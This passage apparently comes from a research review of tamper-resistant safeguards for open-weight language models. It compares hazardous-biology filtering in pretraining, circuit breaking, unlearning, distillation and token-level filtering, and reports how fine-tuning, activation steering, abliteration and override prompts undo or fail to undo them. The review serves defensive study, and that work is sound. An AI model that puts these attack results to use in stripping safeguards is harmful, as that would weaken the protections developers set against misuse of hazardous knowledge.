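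The inequality applies to what the weights contain, which may be more than the model's answers reveal. If unlearning leaves *K* in the weights, *I*(*K*; θ) is above zero and a suitable edit may make the model reveal it.

The argument does not apply to an attacker whose training data or prompt contains the answer, because *m* then includes *K*. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues showed in their attention-rescaling experiments that how quickly a model learns from such data can also depend on parameterization.

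Real facts are also seldom independent of the rest of the training data, so a capable model might work out a missing fact from related ones. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter. A filter will miss some documents as well.

### Filtering biology out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues trained several versions of a 6.9B model from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They built a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms by using a language model to extract them from research papers on hazardous biology. About 8.4% of the pretraining documents contained two or more of these terms.

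The "strong" filter deleted every document that the blocklist flagged. In one test, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The "weak" filter worked the same way for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, which included much more scientific text, it passed the flagged documents to a classifier and deleted only those classified as hazardous. This cut the share of documents deleted in that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Even running the classifier throughout training would have added less than 1% to the total computation.

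| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, without easily guessed questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The second row leaves out 405 questions that three other language models answered correctly from the answer options alone. Such questions inflate WMDP scores, and always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the full set. For the third row, O'Brien and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the four options together, and took the most probable one.

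The filtered models were close to chance on the third test but still 9 or 10 points above it on the second. The filter may have missed some hazardous knowledge, or the models may still have been guessing well from the answer options. Filtering reduced general ability only slightly, and with the weak filter the MMLU score barely changed. However, even without filtering, these models would have known less than current ones of similar size. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the full set of biology questions.

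### Fine-tuning the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model with two full-parameter and two LoRA runs. Each run made two passes through 24,453 papers on hazardous biology, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They compared filtering with circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting, or RR) applied after pretraining. They left out TAR because of the computation it requires and the damage earlier studies had found. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better, by more than a factor of ten according to the paper.

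The published curves average the four runs, so they don't show whether LoRA did better than full-parameter fine-tuning. This matters because averaging across attacks hid LoRA's success against TAR.

In a second experiment, fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no hazardous biology, quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged. The circuit-broken model can't have learned the answers from WikiText, so they must already have been in its weights.

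In the test closest to steering, the attacker optimized changes to the model's activations on 32 questions with known answers, then tried them on the remaining questions. The changes were surprisingly effective when the model could see the four answer options, and this was the only tampering attack in the study that filtering resisted less well than circuit breaking did. They didn't work when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the model general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which would explain the difference even if the model had no hidden knowledge of biology.

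This study did not include abliteration, which would have had little to remove because the models had no chat training and so no trained refusals. The prediction that filtering withstands abliteration rests mainly on the information argument, which is strong if the filter removed the facts.

### A much shorter attack

Rosati and colleagues re-tested the strongly filtered model in their February 2026 paper and got less encouraging results. The table compares that model with nine methods they applied to Llama-3.1-8B, including TAR, RepNoise and RMU.

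| | Filtered model | Nine other methods |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology before the attack | 40.8% | 20% to 34% |
| Learning rate 0.00001 | 47.6% after 510 steps | Above 60% in 23 to 70 steps |
| Learning rate 0.00003 | Above 60% in about 126 steps | Above 60% in 20 to 66 steps |

The filtered model resisted longest at both learning rates, even though it started closer to 60%. But it has a different base model from the others, with much less pretraining, and may simply learn more slowly. Rosati and colleagues note that even the unfiltered version doesn't learn effectively at rates below 0.00001. The first attack was therefore at the bottom of the useful range, so its failure is weak evidence of resistance. The result at 0.00003 is more informative, because there the filtered model took roughly two to six times as long as the others. This modest advantage could come partly from the base model,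 and running the same attack on the unfiltered version would show how much.

These results are hard to reconcile with resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, especially since the attacks by O'Brien and colleagues used a learning rate between these two. Differences in scoring may explain part of the conflict. Llama 3.1 8B got 48.2% before any attack in one paper, while its chat version got 72.4% in the other, so the two groups evidently ran the test differently. O'Brien and colleagues also measured their attacks on the harder sets of questions, where a model that got better at multiple choice could gain far fewer points than on the full test.

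Even 10,000 steps wouldn't be much of a barrier by itself, since the attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. They expect good training data to be harder to get, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. But the papers they used came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so for published knowledge an attacker mostly has to choose the right papers. Data would be a bigger obstacle for practical know-how that nobody has written down.

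### When the prompt contains the answer

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether attackers could supply missing knowledge through the prompt, using 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, which supplied the particular facts they lacked. The models could already read and reason about biology.

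Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts. But fine-tuning the model first and then putting the abstract in the prompt worked against every defence in the study. This isn't surprising, since fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking and the prompt makes up for what the filter removed.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little in such cases, because someone who can find the right document can read it without help. This seems right for looking up a single fact, but less convincing for a novice who needs a model to explain and combine several technical papers.

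The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, rather than only withholding knowledge, by training them on documents that Claude had rewritten to contain errors. This slightly slowed fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions but often raised the models' scores on other tests. They suspect that even false biology made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

### Hidden and absent knowledge

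The WikiText result suggests that circuit breaking hides knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested the difference between hidden and absent knowledge more directly. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages, by minimizing

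Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the English-only model gives to token *i* and *q*ᵢ is the probability from its imitator. The sum is zero only when the two match exactly. It fell close to zero, so the formerly bilingual model now behaved almost exactly like one that had never seen Korean.

When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one relearned it much faster. They found the same pattern in models meant to forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. A model can respond to every prompt like one that never learned the material and still hold the knowledge in its weights, so testing with prompts alone can't show that unlearning worked.

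A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same English-only predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model itself. This suggests a remedy called distillation, in which a developer makes one model unlearn the hazardous material and then trains a new model to copy its outputs. The new model doesn't inherit the old weights, so knowledge that doesn't affect the outputs can't pass to it.

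How well distillation works depends on the unlearning step before it. On arithmetic, the unlearning method RMU cut accuracy to 6.8% on multiplication and division and to 62% on addition and subtraction, compared with 1.3% and 80% for an entropy-based method. Distilling the RMU model helped, but the distilled model was clearly less resistant to relearning than one trained on filtered data.

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, sets the starting weights to

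θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβ*N*

where *N* is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how far the weights move from the unlearned model. With α = 0.25 and β = 0, for example, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.6. A larger α destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair longer. At its strongest setting on the language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

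UNDO worked less well on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. The method slowed the relearning of WMDP material, but the model's MMLU score fell by about 5%, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. That is plausible, but they haven't tested a full-length repair, which would take far more compute.

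Distillation doesn't guarantee that knowledge is gone if the new model starts with the old one's knowledge, as the bilingual experiment showed. Resistance to prompts doesn't guarantee it either. *DUET* (2026) trains a model's weights to reproduce the behaviour of a model instructed to withhold knowledge. A prompt telling the trained model to ignore its instructions raised its score on the forgotten questions only from 6.0 to 7.3. When the instruction to withhold knowledge was just part of the prompt, the score rose from 4.5 to 37.6. The training therefore protects better against users who can only write prompts, but this result isn't evidence about relearning.

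### Does filtering work better at larger scale?

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a few medical sentences can appear in an otherwise harmless article. The most thorough version replaced each medical token with a blank marker that the model didn't learn to predict.

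They measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which compares the computation spent on the filtered model with what an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) makes a similar conversion with a fitted curve

*L* = *aC*^(−β)

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computation used in training, and *a* and β are constants. It follows that

slowdown = (filtered loss / unfiltered loss)^(1/β)

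If β were 0.05, a loss 10% higher would mean a 6.7-fold slowdown, and a loss 56% higher would mean a roughly 7,000-fold one. Fairly ordinary differences in loss can therefore mean very large slowdowns.

For the 1.8B model, Rathi and Radford report a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold with token filtering and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams.

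The advantage was smaller once an attacker started fine-tuning. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text as a 1.8B model unlearned with RMU. The model trained on data with whole documents filtered out, the approach O'Brien and colleagues also used, needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. As models got larger, the amount of text needed fell as a share of pretraining, and it fell faster for RMU than for filtering.

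All these models are small by current standards, and Rathi and Radford warn that much larger ones might learn a dangerous capability from the few examples that a filter misses. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied filters for quality rather than hazards, but found that large enough models can learn even from documents with the words in random order. Casper and colleagues cite a report that a filter was ineffective in the much larger gpt-oss. They think a filter's success may depend on details that developers rarely publish.

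### What filtering can't cover

Filtering seems much less useful against harmful conduct that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7B models from Maini and colleagues' safety-pretraining work, one trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. After fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the ordinary one. It was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that specific scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a willingness to comply or an abusive tone can develop from almost any text. Training-free attacks also weakened safeguards in the study that included SafeLM.

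A filtered model can still learn to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The best token-filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without declining noticeably more of the others. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Abliteration could still remove refusals trained this way, but doing so would expose much less medical knowledge than in an unfiltered model.

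Broad or dual-use knowledge is harder to filter. The skills for attacking a computer system overlap heavily with those for defending it, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether filtering can separate them. They also report that filtering has worked better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics. But removing a whole field takes away more of what honest users need. For example, anyone who wants the model for vaccine research may need much of what a biosecurity filter deletes.

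Developers also have to decide what to filter before pretraining, when they know least about what the model will be able to do. A faulty filter may not become apparent until the end of a long run, and fixing it can mean starting again. One run for O'Brien and colleagues took about five days on 128 GPUs, and a leading model takes far more computing. Filtering too much is easier to correct. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could restore a topic later at reasonable cost. An attacker with the right data could try the same thing, although Rathi and Radford expect that to remain quite expensive.
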